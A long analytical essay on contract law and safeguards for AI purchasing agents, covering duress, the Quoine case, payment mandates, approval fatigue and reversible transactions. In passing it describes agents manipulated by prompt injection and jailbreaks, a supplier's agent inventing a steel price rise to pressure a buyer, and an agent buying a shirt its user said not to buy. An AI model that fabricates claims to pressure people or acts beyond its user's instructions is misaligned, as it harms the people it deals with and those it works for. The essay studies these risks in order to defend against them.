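The best-known case on how contract law treats knowledge when programs make the trades is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98 percent of the exchange's market-making trades, which are standing offers that let other people buy and sell at any time. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Orders on Quoine's exchange gradually thinned out.

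B2C2 also traded there, using software that needed a price to work from. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had therefore programmed it to sell one ether for 10 bitcoin when the order list was empty or nearly so. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Two other customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. On April 19 the exchange's software, which valued their positions against the thin order list, treated them as unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin.

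Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the two customers had believed they were buying at roughly the market price, and that B2C2 knew or should have known of the mistake. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades took place.

Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. They thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about any term of the trades. Because B2C2's algorithm was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, they examined the knowledge of Boonen, who wrote the program and chose its fallback price. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept that price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They considered his knowledge from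 the time he wrote the program until the trades, in case he had noticed a problem later and let the software keep running. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown" the morning after the trades, when the contracts already existed.

Quoine asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face on the floor of an exchange. The majority called this artificial. Both sides had chosen to trade by algorithm and had not bargained for a right to review the results, so the majority saw no basis for giving them one afterward.

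Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the majority left out the surrounding circumstances, which are usually central in a case about mistake, merely because the parties had used computers. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood once they learned what had happened. B2C2 saw at once that something had broken, and nobody suggested that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or anyone else. Mance also named duress and undue influence among the doctrines that courts should adapt to algorithms, even if the parties could have covered the problem in their contract.

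It is doubtful how far the majority's test extends to AI agents. The majority tied it to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had remarked that the law would have to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A court could ask Boonen why he typed the number 10 into his program, but nobody typed 140 into the manufacturer's agent. A language model produced the acceptance in reply to a message that its developers never saw, so asking what they knew about steel parts when they trained it would not help.

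### Whose will the threat has to overcome

Taken literally, the traditional free-will test for duress would mean that software cannot be coerced. A supplier could then safely extort money by threatening an AI purchasing agent instead of a human purchasing manager. The Singapore judges quoted two academics, Low and Mik, who had noticed a similar danger with the doctrine of mistake. Low and Mik thought it could not be right to count only a human's knowledge at the moment of contracting, because anyone who traded by algorithm would then be immune from the doctrine.

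As principal, the manufacturer is a better candidate than the software, since the manufacturer pays the extra 40,000. The supplier will object that the owner was in a meeting and felt no pressure. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the manufacturer can agree to a price (section 14) and receive a message (section 15) without anyone there knowing. If the manufacturer legally received the threat and legally accepted the price, it would be strange to treat the threat as irrelevant because no human read it.

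Another candidate is the deployer, the company that runs the agent as a service and writes its standing instructions. *Quoine* offers some support for this choice, because the judges looked to the person who had determined how the software would behave. But the deployer wrote the instructions months earlier under no pressure, loses nothing if the production line stops, and may have thousands of customers. Its choices can still be useful evidence. If it told the agent to pay up to 150 whenever a supplier threatened to stop deliveries, the instruction would help show that the threat caused the acceptance. The supplier might reply that the deployer had considered the matter in advance and found 150 acceptable. That reply seems weak, because a traveler who decides before a trip to hand over her wallet if anyone pulls a knife is still robbed when it happens.

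The law already protects a principal when somebody coerces its human agent. Under section 166 of the German Civil Code, when a defect of will affects an agent's declaration, the will that matters is the agent's, not the principal's. English and American companies rely on much the same idea whenever they plead duress, because a company can only receive a threat through its people. When Austin stopped delivering gears, Loral's staff made the inquiries and wrote the letter of surrender, and the court asked what choices the company had. But applying the rule for human agents word for word to software brings back the original difficulty, because software has no will that could be defective.

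The most workable solution is probably for courts to stop looking for a will in the agent, since the Restatement's test for duress does not require one. The victim's state of mind does not determine whether the threat was improper or whether the victim had a reasonable alternative, and a court can treat inducement as a question of cause. A judge has to guess whether a human victim would have signed without the threat, but with software an expert might rerun the same model on the same conversation with the threat removed. If the agent accepted 140 in 90 of 100 runs with the threat and in 5 of 100 without it, the manufacturer would have better evidence of inducement than Loral had. The experiment works only if the manufacturer kept the full record and the model is still available, and developers retire old models fairly quickly.

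The supplier's side raises a similar puzzle. Whether a threat is improper can depend on bad faith, and the supplier's agent may have composed the ultimatum by itself. The threat still counts as the supplier's act under section 9, but bad faith is harder to establish, because the supplier's managers may not have known that their software had invented a rise in steel prices. The Singapore majority's attention to later knowledge helps here. Managers who learn that their agent regularly pressures customers this way, and leave it running, should find it hard to deny bad faith. A supplier that never reads its agent's messages would be in a better position, which unfortunately gives suppliers a reason not to read them.

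### Proposals for new rules

UNCITRAL's 2024 model law attributes an automated system's unexpected action to the person who used the system. A separate article bars the counterparty from relying on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. If an agent added three zeros to a customer's usual order of 10 printers, the seller could not safely ship 10,000.

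This rule works better for malfunctions than for pressure. As it becomes widely known that agents give in to repeated demands, a principal will find it harder to argue that it didn't expect its own agent to do so, and counterparties will get better at exploiting the weakness.

The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for European lawmakers, has written model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. These rules also start by treating the assistant's acts as the consumer's, and they preserve the protections the consumer would have had when buying in person or online. They put more emphasis than UNCITRAL does on how companies design the assistant, including the consumer's ability to stop it, so some of the protection comes before the deal. A supporter of contract law can easily accept this, since a consumer who could have stopped a purchase but did not has less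 reason to complain afterward.

### Proving what the agent agreed to

A court can't help a principal who is unable to prove what happened. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* announced an open standard for recording the legal terms of agents' deals. The association runs the standard with the company Integra Ledger, and the founding contributors include Google and IBM.

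The protocol relies on a fingerprint, or hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even a comma gives a different one. Before paying, the buyer's agent downloads the seller's terms and checks them against the fingerprint the seller quoted. The fingerprint then goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree about the terms, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its copy and check whether it matches the one in the payment record.

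The association describes the protocol as an audit trail that does not slow or block a deal. It denies that the protocol is a way to halt risky purchases, as some press accounts describe it. A draft of the specification, *Agent Legal Context*, could explain both accounts. It instructs the buyer's agent to stop if the downloaded terms do not match the quoted fingerprint. A purchase can therefore halt, but only when the buyer's own agent stops it because the seller has supplied the wrong document. The check does not cover the price or the seller's honesty. If the terms match, the protocol would not prevent an agent from paying ten times the market price, though it would help prove that the agent had done so.

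Even the fingerprint is optional, because the draft core standard, Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, requires a seller to publish only a file with a link to its terms. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1*, the advisory guidance for this lowest level, treats an agent as having consented to the terms if it finds them and goes ahead with the purchase.

For the parts order, the protocol would prove that the manufacturer agreed to 140 and on what terms. That mostly helps the supplier, because nobody disputes the price. The manufacturer needs to prove the ten-minute ultimatum, the warning about deliveries and its agent's search for other sellers. None of these would normally appear in the terms, so the manufacturer should keep its own log of the whole exchange. Zweifel-Keegan draws a similar lesson from Ferguson's remark that audit trails "tell the real story". He expects companies to need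 records of who authorized a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced.

### Objections and replies

Principals may never notice that they have a claim. In one experiment with agents that bargained for people, the people who got worse deals did not notice. Defenders of contract law can reply that software makes review easy. A second program could read every message that a purchasing agent received last month and flag threats or sudden price rises. This would help a firm that keeps good logs, but few individuals would review their grocery purchases this way.

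Late discovery also makes it easier for the supplier to argue that the manufacturer affirmed the contract. If the owner finds the supplier's threat seven months later, the supplier may say that the manufacturer knew about it from the start because its agent had read the message. The attribution rules that helped the manufacturer establish the threat would then help the supplier. A fair court would probably count the delay from when a human could reasonably have found out, but this is unsettled.

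Many losses are also too small to justify a lawsuit. If a seller's software pressures 100,000 buyers into overpaying by $3 each, the seller gains $300,000, but no single buyer has a reason to hire a lawyer. Rescission does little to deter such a seller because it only returns the overcharge. If one buyer in ten complained and recovered everything, the seller would still keep $270,000. Supporters can point to class actions and to regulators such as the FTC, which can act for many buyers at once. Some buyers can also ask their card company to reverse a payment. Class actions may be unavailable, though, because a merchant's terms can require individual arbitration, and an agent will accept those terms immediately.

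Merchants can also write terms under which whatever an agent selects counts as the customer's own choice. These terms add less than they appear to, since the law already treats the agent's acts as the customer's in most cases. Although such a clause settles who made the purchase, it doesn't show that the merchant obtained the purchase properly, so a customer could still argue duress or unconscionability. In states that have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a merchant also can't use its terms to remove the customer's rights under section 10(2) or the law of mistake. The clause would hurt customers most when an agent has simply chosen badly, because they had few rights in that situation to begin with.

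The hardest cases involve a counterparty that nobody can find or that has no money left. A buyer can reduce this risk by letting its agent deal only with identified, established sellers, though that is a limit on the agent's authority and not a remedy in contract law. Suing even a solvent, identified counterparty may take years. The *Quoine* trades took place in April 2017, the appeal ended in February 2020, and the trial judge had left the amount of damages for a later stage. Mance pointed out that B2C2's software might have resold the bitcoin at a normal price to an innocent buyer before anyone noticed the error, and a court could then have refused to undo the trades. An agent that trades in seconds can easily pass on goods or money before the other agent's owner can react.

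## The case for limiting what an agent may agree to alone

The manufacturer would not need a court if its agent had been unable to accept the price of 140. Supporters of limited authority would let the agent ask for quotes, compare them and haggle, but only the owner could accept certain deals. A counterparty cannot pressure an agent into a commitment the agent has no power to make, just as a robber gains little by threatening a shop clerk who cannot open the safe.

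The supplier can still threaten the owner, who may also give in. But the owner can phone the supplier's managers and knows which customers would tolerate a late delivery. Owners also differ, so a counterparty cannot use the same script on all of them.

### Limited authority as a bargaining strength

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from having less power. If the other side can see that the negotiator cannot concede, it has to choose between the terms on offer and no deal. One of his examples is a government bound by a law that the legislature will not meet in time to change. Schelling therefore doubted the common advice to pick good negotiators and give them full authority.

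Suppose the supplier in the parts order earns 20 on each part at the contract price, or 20,000 on the remaining 1,000 parts. If the purchasing agent can accept a price of 140, a ten-minute ultimatum could bring the supplier another 40,000. If only the owner can accept, and the owner is away for two hours, nobody can agree within ten minutes. Stopping deliveries then would cost the supplier its 20,000 and invite a lawsuit, so it would probably rather wait. The limit works less well against the threat to stop deliveries, because the owner faces the same choice two hours later. A supplier that can sell the parts to somebody else for 140 may not wait.

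The tactic also depends on the supplier believing in the limit. Car buyers discount a salesman's claim that he has to ask his manager, because any salesman can say it. A signed document would be more convincing, but if it shows that the agent may pay up to 110, the supplier will ask for 110. The manufacturer would do better to reveal which decisions belong to the owner, such as any price change under an existing contract, and keep the figure private.

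Schelling also saw that both sides can bind themselves to limits. If the supplier's agent may not go below 120 and the manufacturer's agent may not go above 110, they will fail to agree, even if both owners would have settled at 115.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A firm can instruct its agent never to pay more than 110, but a model that gives in to repeated demands may also ignore its instructions. A dependable limit has to hold even when the model misbehaves. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and is designed to limit the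 damage it can do.

The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed, machine-readable statements of what an agent may buy or agree to. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out a purchase with the user present:

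1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists its contents. The signature signals that the merchant will fulfill the order.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model.
3. The user reads the mandates there and confirms, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates for the user.
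4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks the mandate and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which checks that the cart has not changed. The merchant's payment processor checks the payment mandate, and both return signed receipts.

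The wallet may also pass the payment mandate to the card network. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, this document contains the merchant's name, the amount, the card or account, and a fingerprint of the checkout. It does not list the goods or the terms. The network could therefore confirm that a user approved a $199 payment to a shoe shop, but not that the agent ordered the right shoes.

Some users want an agent to buy things while they are away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets, for at most $1,000, as soon as they become available. The user signs "open" mandates, which set limits instead of naming a final purchase. Each mandate includes the agent's public key, so no other program can use it, and the designers recommend that it expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds tickets and the merchant signs the checkout,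 the agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that purchase. It presents both sets of mandates to the merchant and the payment companies, which check the purchase against the user's limits. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires any of them that does not recognize a limit to treat the check as failed. The user may then have to come back and approve the purchase directly.

The merchant checks the limits on goods, so the user partly relies on the merchant to enforce rules against itself. A dishonest merchant could skip the check, though the signed records would expose this in a dispute. Payment companies check the limits on money, which normally keeps the user's maximum price hidden from the merchant, but a merchant may act as its own payment processor. Both sides must also support the protocol. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which fits the mandates into a shopping standard called the Universal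 Commerce Protocol, applies them only when the merchant and the agent's platform have both declared support for them.

### Approval for each purchase

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed a rival standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, that authorizes payments one at a time. Under its *Delegate payment* specification, an agent's platform creates a single-use allowance for one merchant and one checkout session, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. In Stripe's version, described in *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to the transaction total and can revoke the allowance before the merchant uses it.

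An allowance therefore cannot cover tickets that are not yet on sale. It also has no field for the user's signature, so the merchant has to trust that the agent's platform asked the user. Stripe's consumer wallet, Link, does ask. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that the agent requests a specific payment, the user gets a notification, and Link releases a one-time card or token only after the user approves. Stripe has since brought the wallet to Muse, Meta's personal agent, which asks consumers to approve the total of every purchase.

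OpenAI has moved away from handling the checkout. Its *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges that the first version of Instant Checkout was not flexible enough, and the company now lets merchants use their own checkout pages. That gives shoppers a better chance to see the merchant's terms before they pay.

### What a spending cap misses

Suppose the manufacturer's agent may spend up to 110 on each part, and the supplier offers to drop its price from 140 to 105 if the manufacturer buys all its parts from this supplier for five years and lets the supplier set the price after the first year. The agent accepts without exceeding its cap. If the factory uses 12,000 parts a year and the supplier later charges 140 while others charge 100, the manufacturer pays an extra 480,000 a year, or 1.92 million over the last four years.

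Less dramatic cases are probably more common. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) describes a procurement agent that places a routine order after the supplier has changed its limit on liability, and no human reads the new wording. Patel also imagines a household agent that buys a replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a subscription.

The Agent Payments Protocol's standard limits would not catch these clauses. They let a user restrict which merchants the agent buys from, which items it buys, how much it pays and when, but not which contract terms it accepts. Developers can define new limits, but they would have to specify exactly how a program should evaluate each one. That is easy for a price but hard for an exclusivity clause in nine pages of prose.

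Even a complete set of limits would only rule out the worst deals. An agent allowed to pay up to 110 can still pay 110 for something worth 90. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* describes a discussion in which engineers and lawyers from the payments industry had detailed answers on identity and consent, but nobody had a settled definition of an agent's loyalty to its user.

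### A mandate for the parts agent

The manufacturer could give its purchasing agent a short mandate along these lines:

| Subject | The agent may do alone | Needs the owner's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Place new orders at up to 110 per part and 110,000 per month | Pay more, or change the price in an existing contract |
| Contract length | Agree to orders that both sides complete within 60 days | Agree to anything longer or to automatic renewal |
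| Exclusivity | Nothing | Promise to buy from one seller only, or to buy a minimum quantity |
| Waivers of rights | Accept terms that the owner has already approved | Give up a claim, limit the seller's liability or agree to arbitration |
| Disclosure | Share quantities, delivery addresses and requested dates | Share stock levels, production deadlines, rival quotes or price limits |

The original ultimatum fails on price. The offer of 105 with five years of exclusivity has an acceptable price but fails on length and exclusivity.

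Software can check the price row by comparing numbers. For the three rows on contract terms, the simplest safe rule is to let the agent accept a document only if its fingerprint matches a version the owner has approved. Patel's altered liability clause would then go to the owner, but so would a corrected spelling mistake, because the check uses no legal judgment. A second language model could sort harmless changes from dangerous ones, but it could make mistakes too, and a seller could write terms designed to fool it.

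The limit in the disclosure row is the hardest to enforce because no bank or merchant checks a message before the agent sends it. The manufacturer could filter outgoing messages, or not tell the agent that the line stops on Thursday. An agent without that fact can't reveal it, but it also can't judge how urgently it needs the parts.

Refusing is also risky, since a stoppage would cost the manufacturer 100,000. The mandate should therefore name a second person who can approve a deal when the owner is away. It could also let the agent buy up to 50 parts at 140 in an emergency. That would risk only 2,000 and might keep the line running until somebody answers.

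### Apparent authority and published limits

A limit the counterparty doesn't know about doesn't always protect the principal, because the counterparty may be able to rely on the agent's apparent authority. Under the Restatement of Agency, the counterparty's reasonable belief in that authority must come from something the principal said or did, so the agent's own assurances are not enough.

Suppose the manufacturer introduced the software to the supplier as its purchasing system, gave it a company email address and paid for its last fifty orders without comment. If courts treat software as they treat a human buyer, the manufacturer could be bound at 140 even though it privately set a limit of 110. The manufacturer could reply that a 40 percent increase on an existing contract, accepted within ten minutes, should have made the supplier ask whether the agent had the power to agree. A judge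 might accept that argument, but the outcome would be hard to predict.

The manufacturer's case is much easier if the supplier has received the agent's mandate. If that mandate reserves price changes for the owner, the supplier cannot reasonably believe that the agent may make one. The manufacturer would only have to show that the agent lacked authority and the supplier knew, whereas for duress it would have to prove a threat and show that it had no alternative. It should still object before paying for parts at 140, because going along with the deal could ratify it.

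The effect is weaker if the manufacturer publishes the mandate on its website and the supplier never looks. Whether that ignorance is reasonable will depend on custom: if most firms come to check mandates before trading, a supplier that does not will have a poor excuse. Mandates can also count against the principal. A signed mandate is strong evidence that the agent had authority for everything within its limits, and a principal who regularly honors deals outside those limits gives the supplier grounds to argue that they no longer apply.

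The parties to a purchase often cannot see what the user authorized. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using access the user granted weeks earlier. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is working on a framework that would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorized. Senator Warner's bill on agents, introduced in July 2026, would direct the US standards agency to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user gave an agent authority.

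Better records would not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its limits. A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference that the AI provider should bear the loss (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026).

### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests for approval stop reading them. If the manufacturer's agent makes 10,000 purchases a year, the owner would get about 40 requests every working day. Reading each for one minute would take 40 minutes, and by the thirtieth request the owner would probably be approving without looking. A counterparty could then hide a bad clause in an ordinary order. Similarly, in the English cases about wives who guaranteed their husbands' debts, counsel complained that the required legal advice had become a charade.

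Companies already seem to be looking for ways for agents to ask users for approval less often. When Stripe announced Link's wallet for agents, it planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without further approval. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* lets users approve either each purchase or a budget.

Supporters of limited authority reply that approvals should be few and reserved for acts that are hard to reverse. If 1 percent of purchases fell outside the mandate, the owner would review about 100 a year and could spend twenty minutes on each. Patel likewise recommends asking for confirmation at high-risk decision points. The amount of money involved is a poor guide to which decisions are high-risk. An order for 200,000 that the seller will cancel for a small fee may need less attention than a free sample whose terms release a legal claim.

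Counterparties will adapt to whatever threshold the owner chooses. A supplier that knows orders above 20,000 need approval can propose six orders of 19,000. The Agent Payments Protocol has an optional budget limit that counts earlier payments toward a total, which would stop this if the owner set one.

The owner's approval is also only as good as the information behind it. A trusted surface will show the right price because no language model controls it, but the agent can still write in the chat that the offer is fair and time is short. If the supplier has persuaded the agent of this, the owner may be approving the deal on the supplier's advice. The approval request should therefore include the supplier's actual messages and the name of someone at the supplier whom the owner can call.

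## The case for transactions that can be undone

An agent can stay within its mandate and still make a bad deal, and an owner who approves a deal may be relying on the supplier's account of it. Contract law can cancel some of these deals, but a lawsuit can take years, as *Quoine* did. Supporters of reversible transactions would arrange a way to undo the deal before the agent makes it. If a neutral third party still holds the manufacturer's money when the owner learns of the ultimatum, the owner can ask for it back without having to collect a judgment from a supplier who may have spent it.

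*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of 435 works had any mechanism for undoing an agent's actions.

### Restoring and compensating

An agent that changes a price in the manufacturer's own records can restore the old figure exactly from a saved copy. It can't reverse a payment that way, because the money is now in the supplier's account, but the supplier can send a refund. Engineers call the refund a compensating action, a later action that offsets an earlier one nobody can erase. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software developers, gives the example of a letter already in the mailbox. The sender can't recall it, but can phone the customer and ask them to ignore it.

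Compensation is often incomplete. A customer may still read a letter after the sender retracts it, for example. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns developers that undoing a job may not return everything to its starting state, and that the undo step can fail. It advises them to make that step safe to repeat. For example, a bank that receives the same refund instruction twice should pay only once.

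Some effects, such as the disclosure of a secret, allow neither restoration nor compensation.

### Sagas

Many jobs take several steps, and the last one may fail after the others have taken effect. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a solution for databases, where long jobs were tying up resources that shorter jobs needed. They split a long job into a series of short transactions, called a saga, and added compensating transactions to undo them. Either every step completes, or the database runs the compensating transactions for the steps that did. If a job has steps A, B and C, and C fails, the database undoes B before A, because B may have depended on A.

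*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. In its example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car. A program logs each tool the agent uses and pairs it with a tool that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". When the car booking fails, the program tries again and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it cancels the hotel and the flight using the confirmation numbers in its log, so the agent's model doesn't have to remember what it has booked.

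In their hardest test, an agent booked flights for three people one at a time, and the researchers made the third booking fail. With their program, the agent correctly cancelled the first two bookings in two runs out of three. Agents that had only a written instruction to recover from failures never did. A stronger model failed all three runs with or without the program. The samples are very small, but they suggest that cancelling even two bookings correctly is hard for an agent.

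Perera and colleagues' program also treats a tool as harmless if it can't find a way to undo the tool's effects. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. It is dangerous for payments, because bank transfers with no cancel function need the most care.

The *saga pattern*, an arc42 guide for software architects, warns against placing an irreversible step, such as a payout or an email, before steps that might fail. It also describes a race condition in which a payment seems to have timed out, the system issues a refund, and then the original charge goes through.

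A saga normally starts its rollback when something goes wrong technically, such as a car company rejecting a booking. If the parts agent accepts 140 under threat, nothing fails technically, because the message arrives, the supplier confirms the price, and the bank pays the invoice. The owner or a monitoring program still has to notice the pressure and start the rollback, so reversible transactions share this weakness with contract law. They mainly make the deal easier to undo once somebody has noticed.

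### Labelling actions in advance

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) proposed labelling every action with one of five classes, based on how far its effects can be undone, so that an agent can check the label before acting. The purchasing examples below are illustrations.

| Class | What recovery involves | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Read a price list | Act alone |
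| R1, restorable | The user can put the earlier state back exactly | Edit a private order file | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known action gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Make a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Give a supplier access to stock records | Ask every time |
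| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Reveal a production deadline | Never act alone |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if somebody recorded it in full, the user can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The third condition excludes most commitments to a counterparty, since the counterparty has by definition seen them. Unlike Perera and colleagues, Waghmare and Sufi treat an unfamiliar action as irreversible until somebody shows otherwise.

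The 536 labelled tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Of these tools, 333 only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115 were labelled R4 and only 31 were labelled R1. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and they don't measure how often agents do irreversible damage. But they do suggest that developers can't assume an agent's actions can be undone.

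People may also disagree about the labels. Sufi, a coauthor, rated 148 of a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches, and only 75 of the ratings matched the draft labels. Sufi agreed about just one of the 31 tools that the draft labeled exactly restorable. In nearly all the other disagreements, Sufi also chose a less reversible class, partly because it was unclear whether to count the chance that an outsider had seen a change. If a coauthor agrees with only half the labels, two firms using the same scheme could easily end up with quite different protections.

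Waghmare and Sufi then applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent to find. The researchers counted the points at which their rules would have required the agent to stop and ask a human, without rerunning anything. Their rules would have stopped all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, while a simpler rule that requires the agent to ask before any change would have stopped 18. Stopping the other 11 depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since a request for a page can carry information to whoever runs it. When the researchers treated those visits as ordinary reading, their rules also stopped only 18.

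In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the new rules would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run for each. The labels therefore caught more attacks while adding almost no approval requests, but they would not help an owner who already gets too many.

Undoing one change can also erase other people's work. In a separate experiment, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed another paragraph, and the researchers then restored the saved copy, which erased the second writer's work in all four trials. Merging the two versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both had changed the same line, the merge left the conflict for a person to resolve. Similarly, if the manufacturer restored its whole system from a backup to remove the price of 140, it could erase genuine orders that arrived after the backup was made.

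### Refusing or rolling back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, made reversibility a condition for acting. Before an agent changes anything, their program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and blocks the action if the lowest score is below 0.80.

The steps fall into five tiers. The last two are irreversible and score 0. A compensating step, in the middle tier, scores *w* × (1 − *l*), where *w* is the confidence of the person who wrote the rule and *l* is a penalty for what the user loses, such as a cancellation fee. With *w* at 0.95, a penalty of 0.1 gives 0.855, and the agent may go ahead. A penalty of 0.2 gives 0.76, so the program blocks the action even if every other step is fully reversible.

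The researchers tried this with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the airline, four models' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale up to 1, but the two models with the highest initial scores did worse. At the shop, one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The actions that the program blocked most often there included returns and exchanges. It classed these as having irreversible outside effects, although a return is how a customer normally undoes a purchase.

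The airline gains may also have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. When Kang and colleagues limited the program to exact inverses, it had none available for the airline tasks and refused almost every change. The one model they tested this way gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full version. Task scores also don't measure how much harm the program prevented, so it is unclear whether its more complex search is better than simply refusing changes.

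*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses reversibility to help users who change their minds while an agent is working. It sorts actions into those that change nothing and those that are reversible, compensable or irreversible. Their main claim is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility", so even a better model can only plan around a settled payment, not take the money back.

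The program finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new instruction, goes back to just before it, and keeps everything earlier. In one run, the user replaced an indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue, and the agent kept eight steps and compensated for one. Across the main experiment, the results were about as good as those from starting again (3.07 against 3.17 on a five-point scale), but starting again threw away 14.6 times as many completed steps. The tools were simulated, so the experiment did not test whether a real restaurant would agree to a cancellation.

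The same method would work if the owner came out of a meeting and rejected the price of 140. The agent could keep the quotes it had gathered and undo only the acceptance and what followed from it. Zhai and colleagues also recommend putting irreversible steps as late as possible and adding cancellation functions to tools that lack them. This seems like good advice whatever model the agent uses.

### Escrow, holds and chargebacks

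Businesses have long had ways to make payments reversible. In escrow, a neutral third party holds the buyer's money and releases it to the seller when an agreed condition is met. With staged payment, the buyer pays for a large order in parts and risks only one part at a time. Hotels often place a hold on a guest's card at check-in, which reserves money without transferring it, and later collect the money or let the hold lapse.

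A chargeback lets a cardholder dispute a charge after paying. The bank that issued the card can credit the money while it investigates. The merchant's bank passes on the merchant's evidence, and the card network's rules determine who bears the loss. American law gives consumers 60 days from the credit card statement to report a billing error in writing.

Some new payment systems for agents lack these protections. x402 is a standard for paying over the web with stablecoins, digital tokens that track an ordinary currency. An agent pays for a piece of data and receives it in the same exchange, and the basic version of the payment is irreversible. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, argue that this suits small data purchases but not flights, plumbers or physical goods, which cost more and which people often cancel. They propose the following process, using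 an escrow program on a blockchain:

1. The seller offers a price, with deadlines and refund rules that nobody can change after the buyer's agent has accepted.
2. The agent authorizes the payment, and the money goes into escrow.
3. When the seller reports delivery, the company operating the system releases the money to the seller.
4. If the seller does not deliver, the operator returns the money. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can reclaim it once the hold expires.
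5. After the seller has the money, the operator can still refund some or all of it for a limited period, according to the seller's rules.

The seller's deadline for issuing a ticket has to leave enough time to release the money before the hold expires. Suppose the hold expires at 6:00 and releasing the money to the seller can take ten minutes. If the seller issues a ticket at 5:55, the buyer could take the money back and keep the ticket, so the design bars the seller from issuing it after 5:50.

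Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that users have to trust the operator. The receipt proves only that the operator's software recorded a delivery report from the seller's system, not that the seller delivered anything. They have published a design but have not yet measured how it performs. *TessPay* (2026) is stricter. It keeps the money locked while an agent works and asks for cryptographic evidence that the agent finished the task.

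These systems mostly protect against sellers who don't deliver, but the manufacturer's supplier will deliver the parts and collect 140 for each. To help the manufacturer, the escrow would need a different condition. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that two users could agree beforehand to reverse a payment if an independent monitor decides that one agent jailbroke the other, meaning that it tricked the other agent's model into ignoring its safeguards. The parties could write a similar condition for wrongful threats or false deadlines, but the monitor would have to recognize them.

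### When an authorized agent buys the wrong thing

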